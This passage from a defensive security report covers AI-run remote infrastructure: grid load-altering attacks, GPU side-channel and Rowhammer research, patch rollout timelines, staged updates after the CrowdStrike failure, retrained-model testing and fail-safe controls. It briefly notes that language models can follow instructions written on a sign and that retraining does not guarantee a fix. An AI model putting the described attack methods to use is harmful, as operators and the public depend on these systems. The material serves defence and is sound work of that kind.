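Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025), in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, criticise the field for relying on artificial test networks. They instead used the British grid operator's published model, which has 36 zones and about 40 gigawatts of demand. In that model, an extra 1,027 megawatts of demand near London lowered the frequency to 48.8 Hz and triggered automatic disconnection. With 500 megawatts of fast-acting batteries on the grid, an attacker needed 1,541 megawatts to trigger it.

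This model is more realistic, but it is based on a 2013 planning document, and the researchers likewise assumed that the attacker had already taken over the devices. They also assumed that the batteries would help protect the grid. If an intruder controlled the batteries, the grid would lose that protection and the attack would be larger.

It would take about 205,000 towers at 5 kilowatts each to reach 1,027 megawatts. Elisa has estimated that Europe's mobile networks are around 100 times the size of its own in Finland, which would mean about 210,000 sites if they were all similar. An attacker would need to control nearly all of them, and they are spread across several separate power grids. An attack on towers alone is therefore unlikely to cause a national blackout, though it could add to an attack through car chargers and home batteries.

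An attack needs less power when the grid is already weakened. In *From Balance to Breach* (2025), a simulated attacker waited until the frequency was outside its normal range, then changed consumption in the same direction as a battery that was correcting it. The frequency began to swing rapidly, although the change in consumption equalled only 15 per cent of the battery's maximum power. The battery was no larger than a megawatt or two, so the percentage cannot be applied to a national grid.

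Local damage is possible even when national reserves are sufficient. *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (2026) warns that a sudden change in load can overload individual power lines. A car fast-charging station is a greater concern than a telecom tower because it draws much more power at a single site.

### Selling spare computing to outsiders

An AI-RAN operator may want to sell computing capacity that its radios do not use. *Weaver* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates from real traffic records and laboratory measurements that 40 to 85 per cent of a site's GPU capacity goes unused. The estimate covers sites where the GPU does only the heaviest part of the radio processing, so a GPU that did more of it would have less unused capacity.

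Blackman (2026), in *AI-RAN*, describes hosting AI for others on radio equipment as immature and speculative. But the equipment vendor 1Finity argues that better radio performance alone will not pay for the hardware, and urges operators to sell the spare capacity to businesses (de Looper, 2026, *1Finity*).

Outside customers bring software that the operator did not write and may not be able to inspect. Even non-malicious software can disrupt the radios. *Eunoia* (Wu, Milenković and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on an Nvidia GH200, a module that combines a processor with a GPU. A 5G cell with four simulated phones shared the GPU with a language model for controlling robots, and nothing managed the sharing. The language model took most of the GPU, and the radio software missed its three-millisecond deadline for processing phone signals. After 120 seconds, the radio network stalled.

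A malicious customer could cause the same failure deliberately. If the operator's scheduling software placed that customer's job at hundreds of towers, the customer could disrupt them all at once without breaking into the central controller.

Reserving a fixed part of the GPU for the radio can protect it, but wastes capacity. In an emulated network with up to 27 cells, Wu and colleagues found that reserving 108 of the GPU's 132 processing units protected the radio but slowed down the language model, while reserving only 52 reduced the radio's data rate. Their system predicts how many units the radio will need in the next fraction of a millisecond and gives the rest to the AI. It kept the radio within its deadline, but it is an early prototype, and the researchers have not settled how to share the remaining units among several AI customers.

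Sharing methods also differ in how well they separate the users. Xue and colleagues compare them:

| Nvidia sharing method | What it separates | Time to change the division |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Processing units and memory | About 7 seconds |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Processing units, without a guarantee | About 0.3 seconds |
| Green Contexts | Processing units only | About 10 microseconds |

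Only Green Contexts are fast enough to follow the radio's changing demand, but they do not separate memory. That may be acceptable for an operator's own AI software. An operator that sells computing capacity to outside customers needs MIG's stronger separation, so it must reserve enough capacity for the radio's busiest moments, which leaves less to sell.

Even MIG does not separate customers completely. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each block of the processor's memory and moves busy blocks closer to the GPU. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found that all partitions share one limited set of counters. A customer can fill that set, watch when its own blocks move, and infer what a neighbour is doing. The researchers also found a leak in the driver software that all partitions share, which let them identify a neighbour's language model with about 90 per cent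 accuracy and estimate the length of its text to within five tokens (short pieces of words) on average.

Two cooperating programs in separate partitions could also secretly exchange about 8,500 bits a second, enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in about 0.03 seconds. The attacker would first need a program in the partition that held the key. Nvidia does not consider the finding a security issue, because the leaked information is coarse and, it argues, customers who distrust each other do not share the connection between processor and GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the attack does not require them to share it. An operator could reasonably accept the leak of a neighbour's workload type, but should not rely on the partition to isolate its radio software.

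Other attacks change data. *Rowhammer* means accessing rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to do this on an Nvidia GPU. It flipped eight bits on an A6000, a workstation card, and showed that such changes could reduce an AI model's accuracy by up to 80 per cent. *GPUBreach* (2026) altered the tables that control access to GPU memory, then took over the host computer. *GPUThor* (2026) extended Rowhammer to GPUs with error-correcting memory, which is supposed to repair flipped bits.

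An attacker needs only permission to run ordinary GPU programs, which is what an outside customer buys. However, these attacks targeted cards with GDDR6 memory, and the GH200's GPU uses a different type. An operator should therefore check which memory its servers use before deciding how much the results matter.

The UK code would make such sharing difficult for a British operator. Customers receive GH200 partitions through *containers*, which package programs separately but share one operating system. Under the code, containers don't count as a security boundary, because operators should assume that an attacker in one can take over the host and every other container on it. Virtual machines normally separate users better, but the code treats that protection as lost when a virtual machine controls hardware directly, as one with its own GPU might.

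A cautious operator would therefore put outside customers on a separate server, with its own network connection and no route to the radio equipment. This gives up most of the savings from sharing, but the operator could still use spare capacity on the radio server for its own AI software.

### Approvals, rate limits and regional controllers

With *two-person approval*, a command takes effect only after a second person authorises it. This suits rare changes with wide effects, such as installing a new model, lowering the battery's minimum charge or creating an administrator account. It cannot work for everyday battery commands, because the grid operator's requests arrive every few seconds.

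The sites have to check the approvals themselves. If the central controller checks them, an intruder there can record two approvals that nobody gave. Each approver should sign the change on a separate device, and the site should reject the change unless both signatures are valid. The approvers also need to see the change itself, since an intruder could falsify the controller's description of it. Two people who approve 50 routine changes a day will probably stop reading them, so the list of changes that need approval should be short.

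A *rate limit* restricts how many sites can change within a given time. If an operator allowed new models or settings at only 20 sites an hour, an intruder would need more than four days to reach all 2,100. Staff who noticed after 12 hours would have 240 altered sites to repair. But an urgent security fix would also take more than four days, so the operator needs a faster route for emergencies. It is sensible to require two people to approve its use.

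A site cannot detect how many others have received the same order, so the operator needs a separate service, with its own hardware and administrators, to count the sites. The service could issue signed permits for 20 named sites each hour, and a site without a permit would reject the change. An intruder in the central controller could choose which sites to attack, but only 20 each hour.

Rate limits give less protection against malicious battery commands. The central controller must be able to switch 420 sites a minute to deliver the whole fleet's reserve within five minutes, and an intruder could do the same. A limit on energy is more useful. If each power controller stops discharging its battery when 15 kilowatt-hours remain, the tower keeps three hours of backup at 5 kilowatts, whatever commands the central controller sends. The central controller must not be able to lower that limit by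 itself.

Separate controllers reduce the number of sites that one intruder can reach. Fingrid requires one for each *bidding zone*, an area with a single wholesale electricity price, but all of Finland is one zone. An operator could go further and run seven controllers with 300 sites each, so that an intruder in one could move only 1.5 megawatts. In simulations cited in the car-charging paper, dividing up the control network reduced the loss of supply in the worst attack by up to half.

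The seven controllers would need separate administrator accounts, and an intruder in one should not be able to reach the others. They would probably still run the same software and the same model, so a flaw or backdoor could affect all of them. Dividing the fleet by region also means that every tower in an area could lose its backup power together. For batteries, the operator could instead assign neighbouring towers to different controllers, so that each area kept some phone coverage. This would suit radio settings less well, because neighbouring towers often have to coordinate them.

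For some reserve products, an operator can avoid central power commands. Fingrid allows a central system to send each site nothing but the amount of reserve sold, at least three hours ahead. Each site then acts on its own measurements of the grid's frequency. An intruder could still falsify the amounts, but could not order every battery to switch at a chosen second. The automatic frequency restoration reserve that Elisa provides depends on a signal from the grid operator, so its batteries still need central commands, and the limits at each tower matter more.

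## Why security updates reach remote sites late

An operator can often install a security fix in a data centre within a day, but the same fix may take three months to reach the last tower in a fleet. Until then, an attacker who knows the flaw can exploit it at that tower. A site's *exposure window* lasts from when attackers can first exploit a flaw until the operator closes it there.

Some of the delay comes from slow connections and equipment that cannot easily be stopped. Careful operators add the rest deliberately by updating a few sites first, because a faulty update can disable every site that receives it and nobody is there to repair the damage.

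### One update, step by step

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the industrial computer that links each of an operator's 2,100 towers to the central controller. The flaw lets anyone who can reach the computer's administration page run their own program on it.

| Step | What happens | What delays it at a remote site |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The manufacturer announces the flaw | The operator may not know which sites have the affected version |
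| Vendor fix | The manufacturer releases corrected software | The computer contains other companies' software, and its maker has to wait for their fixes |
| Operator test | Engineers try the fix in a laboratory | Sites built over many years have many combinations of hardware and settings |
| Maintenance slot | The operator picks a time for the work | Radios or pumps may have to stop, and a technician should be within reach |
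| Download | The site fetches the file | The mobile link is slow and may drop out |
| Signature check | The computer confirms who approved the file | A wrong clock or an expired certificate can make it reject a genuine file |
| Restart | The computer loads the new software | Ageing hardware may not start again |
| Health check | The computer tests itself and contacts the central controller | Some faults take days to appear |
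| Rollback | If the check fails, the computer returns to the old version | The flaw is open again while engineers look for the cause |

The first two steps are outside the operator's control. PHP is a programming language that runs many websites and some devices' administration pages. In October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws that let a stranger run programs on a web server. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the problem for two years.

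The flaws went back to PHP 5.4, but OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists finished fixes for only the four newest version lines and corrected source code for three older ones. A manufacturer whose device contains an even older version has to adapt the fix on its own or move to a newer version, which may break other software on the device.

The wait for a maintenance slot depends on what the site does. A mobile operator can restart one tower's computer at three in the morning while neighbouring towers cover for it. A village's only pumping station has to wait until the storage tank is full. If an industrial plant stops for maintenance once a year, a fix that arrives the week after the stop may wait almost twelve months.

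Slow links delay updates. An update that includes a small AI model might be 8 gigabytes, or 64,000 megabits. Downloading it takes about 1.8 hours at 10 megabits a second and about 18 hours at 1 megabit a second, which is all the spare capacity some rural links have.

If such a link drops at random every six hours on average and the download has to restart each time, only about one attempt in 20 will succeed. Software that can resume an interrupted download avoids this. The sender's connection can also cause delays, because sending 2,100 copies means transferring 16.8 terabytes, which takes at least 37 hours at one gigabit per second.

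For ordinary software, the operator can send only the parts that changed. If those make up 5 per cent of the file, the slow site can download them in less than an hour. This helps much less with a retrained model, because most of its weights may have changed. An operator that retrained the model with LoRA could leave the main model unchanged and send only the small set of extra weights.

Checking an update's signature takes seconds, but the check gives no protection if the owner has left it switched off, as happened at the Polish wind farms. The restart is the riskiest step because a computer that fails to start cannot receive a fix.

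### Two copies and the problem with old versions

With *two-copy storage*, a computer keeps two complete versions of its software and runs one of them. An update proceeds as follows:

1. The computer runs copy A and writes the update over copy B. A power cut during this step damages only the copy that is not in use.
2. The computer checks B's signature and marks B for one trial start.
3. The computer restarts from B. A *watchdog*, a separate timer, will restart it again if the software freezes.
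4. If B passes the health check, it becomes the permanent choice. If B crashes or fails the check, the next restart goes back to A.

The health check must include contact with the central controller. If a tower's new software runs the radios perfectly but cannot use the modem, somebody has to drive there. It is safer for the computer to go back to A if it has not reached the controller within, say, half an hour. The computer will sometimes reject a good update because the mobile network was down, but then the update only has to be tried again.

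Two-copy storage needs twice the space, so the 8-gigabyte update takes up 16. A bad update to the small program that chooses between the copies can still disable the site, because there is often only one copy of that program. The new version may also convert the site's settings to a format the old version cannot read, so the computer has to keep the old settings as well.

Being able to reinstall an old version also helps attackers. The old version still has a valid signature, so an intruder could install it and use the flaw that the update fixed. *Downgrade protection* prevents this. The hardware stores a minimum version number that can only increase, and the computer will not start any version below it.

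Raising the minimum allowed version too early would prevent the operator from rolling back an update. The operator could install version 8 while the minimum is still 7, watch the site for a week, and then raise the minimum to 8. During that week, an intruder can also go back to version 7. A week is reasonable for an ordinary fix, but if attackers are already using the flaw, the operator should raise the minimum as soon as the first health checks are complete.

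An attacker who controls the site's connection can simply block updates, so that the computer cannot detect that they exist. The operator can counter this by regularly sending each site a signed notice of the current version that expires after a few days. A site without a valid notice raises an alarm, but a cut cable triggers the same alarm.

### The CrowdStrike failure and staged rollout

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon protection software. The file contained data for recognising attacks, not new program code. The file referred to 21 input values, but Falcon supplied only 20 and tried to read one that did not exist. Falcon runs in the most privileged part of Windows, so the error crashed the computers.

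CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because earlier files accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it. A checking tool also approved the file because of a bug.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the fix. Staff had to start these computers in recovery mode and delete the file by hand, often after typing a long key to unlock the encrypted disk. At an unattended site, each repair would have required a trip.

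In a *staged rollout*, the operator sends an update to a few sites first and to the rest only if those stay healthy. CrowdStrike's customers could already keep some computers one or two program versions behind, but the data files went to everyone at once. If the company had sent the file to 1 per cent of the computers and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staging for these files too.

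An AI model's weights, written instructions and alarm thresholds are also data files, and a faulty one can stop a site as effectively as bad code. An operator that rolls out software in stages but sends each new model to the whole fleet at once is repeating CrowdStrike's mistake.

An operator with 2,100 towers might update 20 sites in the first stage and 200 in the second, waiting a day after each. If a fault affects 5 per cent of the fleet, 20 sites chosen at random have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one affected site, and 60 sites have a 95 per cent chance. The operator can improve on random choice by including every hardware version and some sites with slow links. The first sites should also be close to a depot and have neighbours that can take over their traffic.

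During each wait, the towers not yet updated still have the flaw. CrowdStrike sent its data files quickly because they were meant to stop new attacks. If attackers are already breaking in, an operator might reduce each wait to an hour, which would still catch a crash at startup. It would miss a fault that takes ten days to fill the memory, but two-copy storage lets the operator return to the previous version if that happens.

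### The slowest tenth of the fleet

Suppose the manufacturer releases the fix on day 0 and attackers have a working exploit on day 3. The operator fixes 90 per cent of the sites by day 7, another 8 per cent by day 30 and the last 2 per cent by day 90. One site that is open to attack for one day counts as one *site-day*. If *n* sites receive the fix on day *t* and the exploit appears on day *e*, their exposure is:

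n × (t − e)

| Share of fleet | Sites | Fixed on | Days exposed | Site-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,890 | Day 7 | 4 | 7,560 |
| 8% | 168 | Day 30 | 27 | 4,536 |
| 2% | 42 | Day 90 | 87 | 3,654 |
| Total | 2,100 | | | 15,750 |

The slowest 10 per cent of sites account for 52 per cent of the total. The calculation assumes every site in a group receives the fix on the group's last day, so the real figure would be somewhat lower.

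An operator that reports "90 per cent patched within a week" has therefore dealt with less than half of the exposure. If each exposed site has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an intrusion per day, the chance of at least one intrusion across the fleet is 79 per cent. Even if the operator had fixed the first 1,890 sites before the exploit appeared, the chance of at least one intrusion among the other 210 would still be 56 per cent. Where sites share passwords or can contact one another, an attacker who breaks into one of those 210 may be able to reach other sites too.

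Updating the last 42 sites by day 30 would save 2,520 site-days of delay, compared with 1,890 for updating the first 1,890 sites a day earlier. Visiting the 42 sites is probably the better choice, because cutting a day from testing makes a bad update more likely at every site. The last 42 also tend to be the same sites each time, such as those with a faulty modem or discontinued hardware, so one visit can shorten the delay for many later updates.

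### How quickly attackers moved in 2026

An exploit on day 3 is a more realistic assumption than it used to be. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, found that the average time from the release of a fix to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023.

Defenders did not speed up to match attackers. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the flaws it examined in gateways and similar internet-facing devices during the year, taking a median of 32 days. Those figures cover all industries, and industrial sites also have to wait for a maintenance slot. Some of the gateways at the Polish wind farms had contained serious flaws for long periods.

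AI has since made it cheaper to find flaws. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Searchlight Cyber used the model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to look for flaws in WordPress, which runs hundreds of millions of websites. In roughly ten hours, with about $25 of computing, they found a way to take over a site without a password.

WordPress released a fix on 17 July, and the first attacks began about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). The fix helped the attackers because they could compare the old and new code to see what had changed. Jong (2026), in *Ninety minutes*, counts more than 65,000 attempts that his company, Patchstack, blocked in the following days. Searchlight Cyber gives a slower timeline, with effective attacks in less than two days. The accounts may differ because early attempts often fail, and Patchstack sells protection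 against such attacks. Both timelines are shorter than the three days in the example.

Details of PHP2Shell leaked before the fix was ready. One of the decoy servers OffSeq runs to observe attackers received a request resembling the attack about 16 hours before the fix came out on 21 October. The decoys could record attempts but could not show whether those attempts would have worked.

Several large organisations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their websites. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the response was an overreaction. OffSeq had seen only nine source addresses in the first 48 hours, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported confirmed attacks, but not on a mass scale. The rush to patch may be one reason there were no mass attacks, so their absence is weak evidence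 that the rush was unnecessary.

Sometimes attackers know of a flaw long before the manufacturer does. *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (webhosting.today, 2026) quotes a hosting company that saw attempts to exploit a flaw in cPanel, a tool for managing web servers, 64 days before the public warning. That date does not fully agree with other public statements. A similar delay in the example fleet would mean about 156,000 site-days of exposure, only 14 per cent of it after the fix was available. Keeping the equipment off the internet would therefore help, while faster updates would make little difference.

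WordPress and PHP are attractive targets because huge numbers of identical copies are exposed to the internet. So are popular brands of gateway, and an operator should expect attacks on its gateways within hours or days of a flaw becoming public. The operator has more time to patch a power controller behind a well-isolated private APN, because an attacker first has to get into the network.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the tools as AI agents that search exhaustively, learn from each failure and cost little to run. The attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC considers nearly all of them preventable with ordinary good practice. The agents are also easy to detect for now because they make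 a lot of noise on a network.

Three weeks earlier, officials had said that the surge in newly discovered flaws had not yet led to a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible if attackers are mostly using AI against old weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and missing updates. Fleets with many unpatched sites have plenty of these weaknesses.

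The number of fixes is growing too. The NCSC's chief executive said large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system in much industrial equipment, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* attributes the increase to decades of postponed technical work that AI can now exploit at scale. If a supplier releases an update every month and the slowest sites take 90 days to install each one, those sites are always about three updates behind.

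KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that in December the NCSC went further and wanted organisations to expose less equipment to the internet and install fixes within hours. It also reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. Few operators could safely update thousands of towers that fast. Exposing less equipment is more realistic, and it also helps against flaws that nobody has disclosed yet.

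### Deadlines in Britain and duties in the EU

British telecom operators must install fixes within a period that suits the severity of the risk. The code of practice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gives maximum times, counted from the day the supplier releases the fix. These limits depend on the flaw's score on CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10, and on whether outsiders can reach the affected interface.

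| Interface | Attackers already use the flaw | Critical (9.0–10) | High (7.0–8.9) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externally exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Internally exposed | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days | Normal patching cycle |

An operator might count a tower's private APN connection as internal and allow itself a month to patch a critical flaw. Given the Polish attacks, counting the connection as external would be safer unless the operator has confirmed by testing that the sites cannot reach one another.

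Under the code, someone sufficiently senior must make any decision to take more than 14 days over a fix and record it in writing. The operator should also have strong temporary protection until the fix is in place. In the worked example, attackers have an exploit on day 3, so the limit is 14 days, and the operator would miss it at 210 sites.

An operator that updated all 2,100 sites on day 14 would meet the deadline but have 23,100 site-days of exposure, almost 50% more than the operator that missed it. The deadline helps force a decision about the slowest sites but is a poor target for the rest.

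According to the code, operators can save time by asking suppliers to release important security fixes separately from new features and by automating their testing. Operators should keep control of suppliers' automatic updates so that a supplier cannot send a file to every tower at once, as CrowdStrike did with its customers' computers.

The UK government had also proposed restarting network equipment at least once a month, because some malware exists only in a device's working memory and disappears when the device restarts. Most respondents to the proposal objected, saying that it was impractical in large networks and that frequent mass restarts could cause more harm than they prevented.

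For the example fleet, the rule would have meant 25,200 restarts a year. If one in a thousand failed, technicians would have made about 25 extra visits a year. The government dropped the monthly interval, and the final code recommends periodic restarts, done during normal updates where possible. It gives priority to high-risk equipment, such as devices that face outside networks.

The duties that the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) places on manufacturers take effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists three required reports: an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after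 a fix or other remedy is available.

The reports go through a single online platform to national response teams and ENISA, and the response teams can delay sharing them in exceptional circumstances. The reporting rules set no deadline for the fix, since the last reporting period begins only once a fix exists. An operator may therefore hear of an attack on its equipment weeks before it can install a fix.

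Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must support a product by dealing with its security flaws for at least five years, or for its expected life if that is shorter. Five years is short for industrial equipment, which often stays in use for 15 or more. The European Commission can set longer minimums for types of product whose makers offer too little support. Equipment sold before 11 December 2027 is mostly exempt from the support duty, but the reporting duty covers it.

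The Act separates security updates, which a product should normally install automatically, from updates that add functions, according to the European Parliament's *Horizontal cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*. The Act's preamble exempts products for professional and industrial networks from automatic installation, because an automatic update could interrupt operations, for example at a pumping station. An operator with sites in both Britain and the EU can therefore stage its updates the same way in both.

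### Software fixes and model changes

A security fix to ordinary software should leave the site's normal behaviour unchanged, so any difference in a test is suspect. A retrained model is supposed to behave differently, so somebody has to judge whether a difference is an improvement or a new fault.

Suppose the supplier retrains the battery controller's model to fix a weakness. The new version may handle the weak case correctly but discharge batteries too far in cold weather, which the old version never did. The operator therefore has to repeat all the model's safety tests, including those unrelated to the weakness.

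Testing can miss rare mistakes. If a model makes no dangerous decisions in 3,000 test cases, its true rate of dangerous decisions could still be as high as 0.1 per cent, by the rule of three at 95 per cent confidence. If each of 2,100 sites needs a decision every five minutes, the fleet makes about 605,000 decisions a day, and a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about 600 dangerous ones daily.

The operator can collect more cases by running the new model in *shadow mode*, where it receives live readings and produces decisions but the equipment still follows the old model. One day across the fleet would supply 200 times as many cases as the laboratory test. Shadow mode cannot show how a battery would have responded to a decision the equipment did not follow, so the operator still needs a staged rollout and fixed limits at each site.

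Testing a new model can take weeks, so an urgent software fix should never have to wait for one in the same package. Even without a new model, an update to a GPU's driver or math libraries can change how the GPU rounds numbers, which may reverse a decision close to a threshold. Before approving such an update, engineers can run a fixed set of inputs through the model and check that its decisions stay the same.

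Rollback also needs more care. An older model could misread data from newer software because it may expect readings in a different order or unit. The operator should store the model, its software and its settings as a tested set and restore them together. If someone has poisoned the training data, the previous model may be poisoned too, so two copies at the site are not enough. The central controller then needs an archive that goes back to before the attack.

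Some weaknesses have no complete fix. Retraining can make a jamming detector harder to fool, or a language model less likely to follow instructions written on a sign, but it guarantees neither. An operator that marks such a weakness as "patched" will stop watching for it. Operators should instead keep it on the list of open risks and not authorize the model to do anything that would be dangerous if somebody misled it.

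### When no fix is available

Sometimes the operator cannot install an update because the manufacturer has closed, the support period has ended or the equipment must keep running. Switching off the vulnerable feature is often the quickest remedy. Two days after the PHP2Shell fixes, PHP's developers warned of another way to attack some unusually configured websites. They recommended turning off one feature instead of issuing an emergency fix, according to The Hacker News (2026).

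If the site needs the feature, the operator can restrict who can reach it. In the example, the flaw is in an administration page, so a firewall rule could block access to that page from all but one maintenance computer in the data centre. If the operator applied the rule everywhere on day 4, a day after the exploit appeared, the exposure would fall from 15,750 site-days to 2,100. A firewall rule is a few lines of text and usually needs no restart, so it can reach a slow site within seconds.

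Such a rule can fail in ways that an installed fix cannot. An intruder who takes over the maintenance computer can still reach the page, and so can someone who opens the cabinet and plugs in a laptop. A technician may also remove the rule later because nobody remembers its purpose. The operator should record why each rule exists, test from outside that it works, and set a date to review it.

If an AI function has a flaw, the operator may be able to switch off the AI and leave the site running on fixed settings. A traffic junction can return to timed lights, and a tower can stop using its battery to trade electricity. The site loses some efficiency or income, but the operator is no longer under pressure to install a half-tested model.

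Eventually it may be cheaper to replace the equipment. The Record reports that the NCSC has cautioned that some older technology may no longer be viable if nobody can secure it. Replacing equipment across thousands of sites is slow. After industry objections, the UK government softened a proposed demand that operators have a "fully funded" plan for removing equipment whose support has ended. An operator that cannot afford to replace everything should start with equipment that faces the internet or can reach other sites, while an old controller with no network connection can wait longer.

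## Keeping sites safe during an attack and restoring them

Attackers will reach some sites before the operator has installed the fixes there. The operator can no longer trust the AI at those sites, or anything else on the same computer. The equipment has to stay within safe limits until someone restores the computer, which may take weeks if the attack hit the whole fleet.

### Limits that do not depend on the AI

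A hypothetical pumping station fills a village's 200-cubic-metre water tank. The pump delivers 60 cubic metres an hour and the village uses 20. An AI model picks the cheapest hours to pump. Two float switches in the tank connect directly to the pump's starter. The upper one stops the pump when the tank holds 180 cubic metres, and the lower one starts it at 60.

If an intruder orders the pump to run non-stop, the upper switch stops it before the tank overflows. If they order it to stay off, the lower switch starts it with three hours of water left. They could still burn out the motor by starting and stopping it every few seconds, so the station also needs a timer relay that allows one start every ten minutes. With these safeguards in place, an intruder on the network can do little more than waste electricity and keep the tank emptier than it should be.

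These limits work because they contain no software that an intruder could change remotely. A pressure-relief valve and a battery's low-voltage cut-off can work the same way. The limits also restrict the AI. Raising the lower switch to 120 cubic metres would guarantee the village six hours of water instead of three, but the model could then shift only half as much pumping to cheap hours.

A *backup controller* handles what switches cannot. This is typically a PLC with a short, fixed program that can run the site without AI, though less efficiently. In normal operation, the AI computer sends the PLC a numbered request every ten seconds. The PLC accepts a request only if the number has gone up and the requested setting passes two tests:

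lowest ≤ request ≤ highest

|request − current setting| ≤ r × t

Here *r* is the fastest change the equipment can safely make and *t* is the time since the last accepted request. If the PLC rejects three requests in a row, or receives none for 30 seconds, it switches to its own program.

The AI computer must not be able to reprogram the PLC. Some PLCs have a key switch that blocks program changes, but somebody then has to visit the site to update the program. If the program rarely changes, the protection is usually worth the extra visits.

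As a last resort, a technician can turn a switch from "remote" to "local" and run the equipment by hand. This works only if the technician can reach the site in time and still knows how to run it manually.

### Safe states for different equipment

A *safe state* is the condition that equipment falls back to when its controller fails or cannot be trusted. Switching everything off is often the wrong choice of safe state.

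| Equipment | Safe state | What would do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile tower | Keep transmitting on grid power with fixed settings | Switching off, which may block emergency calls |
| Healthy tower battery | Stay connected and charged, and ignore trading commands | Disconnecting, which leaves the tower without backup power |
| Overheating tower battery | Disconnect from the charger and the radios | Charging further, which could start a fire |
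| Traffic lights | Run on fixed timings | Going dark at a busy junction |
| Chemical process that produces heat | Stop adding ingredients, but keep cooling and stirring | Cutting all the power |

If a tower's battery overheats, it has to disconnect, even if that takes the tower off the air. The operator has to set this priority in advance and build it into the battery's own protection circuit, because nobody will be at the site to decide.

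Suppose the tank in the chemical process holds two tonnes of liquid and the reaction releases 50 kilowatts of heat. If warming one kilogram of the liquid by one degree takes 2.5 kilojoules, the tank heats up by 0.6 °C a minute once the cooling stops, and a safety margin of 30 °C would last 50 minutes. But many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C. If this one does, the margin would last only about 21 minutes, and a technician 40 minutes away would arrive too late. This process therefore needs a backup controller and an emergency power supply to reach its safe state, whereas the traffic lights need only a timer.

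### When cutting the network link does harm

Disconnecting a hacked network can make things worse. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), written with four other US government bodies, warns that aggressively isolating OT systems can disrupt critical processes and may cause safety incidents.

Suppose another village's tank stands on a hill five kilometres from its pump and reports its water level over the mobile network. If the operator cuts the link, the pump's controller no longer receives the level and needs a fallback program, such as running the pump for one hour in every three, which would match average use at the first village. Cutting the link also stops fire and door alarms from reaching the operator and prevents remote repairs.

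CISA recommends designing each part of an OT network to keep working without outside connections. The response plan should state which systems to disconnect, when to do it, and who may order it. If intruders have reached the safety network, shutting the process down may be right, because losing money is better than endangering people. If they have reached only a disconnected engineering computer, there is little reason to stop the plant.

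An operator can also cut the link partially, blocking commands to the sites but letting readings out. To find out which types of site can cope with a full disconnection, it could disconnect one of each for a day, with a technician present.

The guide is mainly about *zero trust*, a security approach in which nobody gets access just for being on the internal network. The system checks each user and device continually because an intruder may already be inside. By contrast, the private APN in the Polish attack let in anyone with the right SIM card.

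In their guide, CISA and its partners consider it neither reasonable nor feasible to copy office-style zero trust into operational technology (OT). Old controllers often cannot check a user's identity, so the guide recommends doing this on a *jump host*, a hardened computer that all remote users must pass through to reach them. CISA and its partners also prefer signing messages to encrypting them, partly because an expired encryption certificate could halt the equipment.

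The guide calls emergency access "non-negotiable" because a strict login system could lock out the person trying to prevent an accident. Each site needs its own emergency password, which staff should replace after every use. The guide notes that many OT systems use physical presence as the second proof of identity. This is easy in a staffed factory, but at a remote tower it means a visit for every protected change.

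### The joint guidance on AI in OT

The most direct official advice on AI in such equipment is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published in December 2025 with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It has four principles:

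1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and the training that staff need.
2. Consider whether AI is the right tool for the job, and what it means for data and suppliers.
3. Set up governance and testing.
4. Build oversight and fail-safe mechanisms into the system.

In their guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC hold people ultimately responsible for safety. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how bad the AI's results must get before they make the switch, and their emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI.

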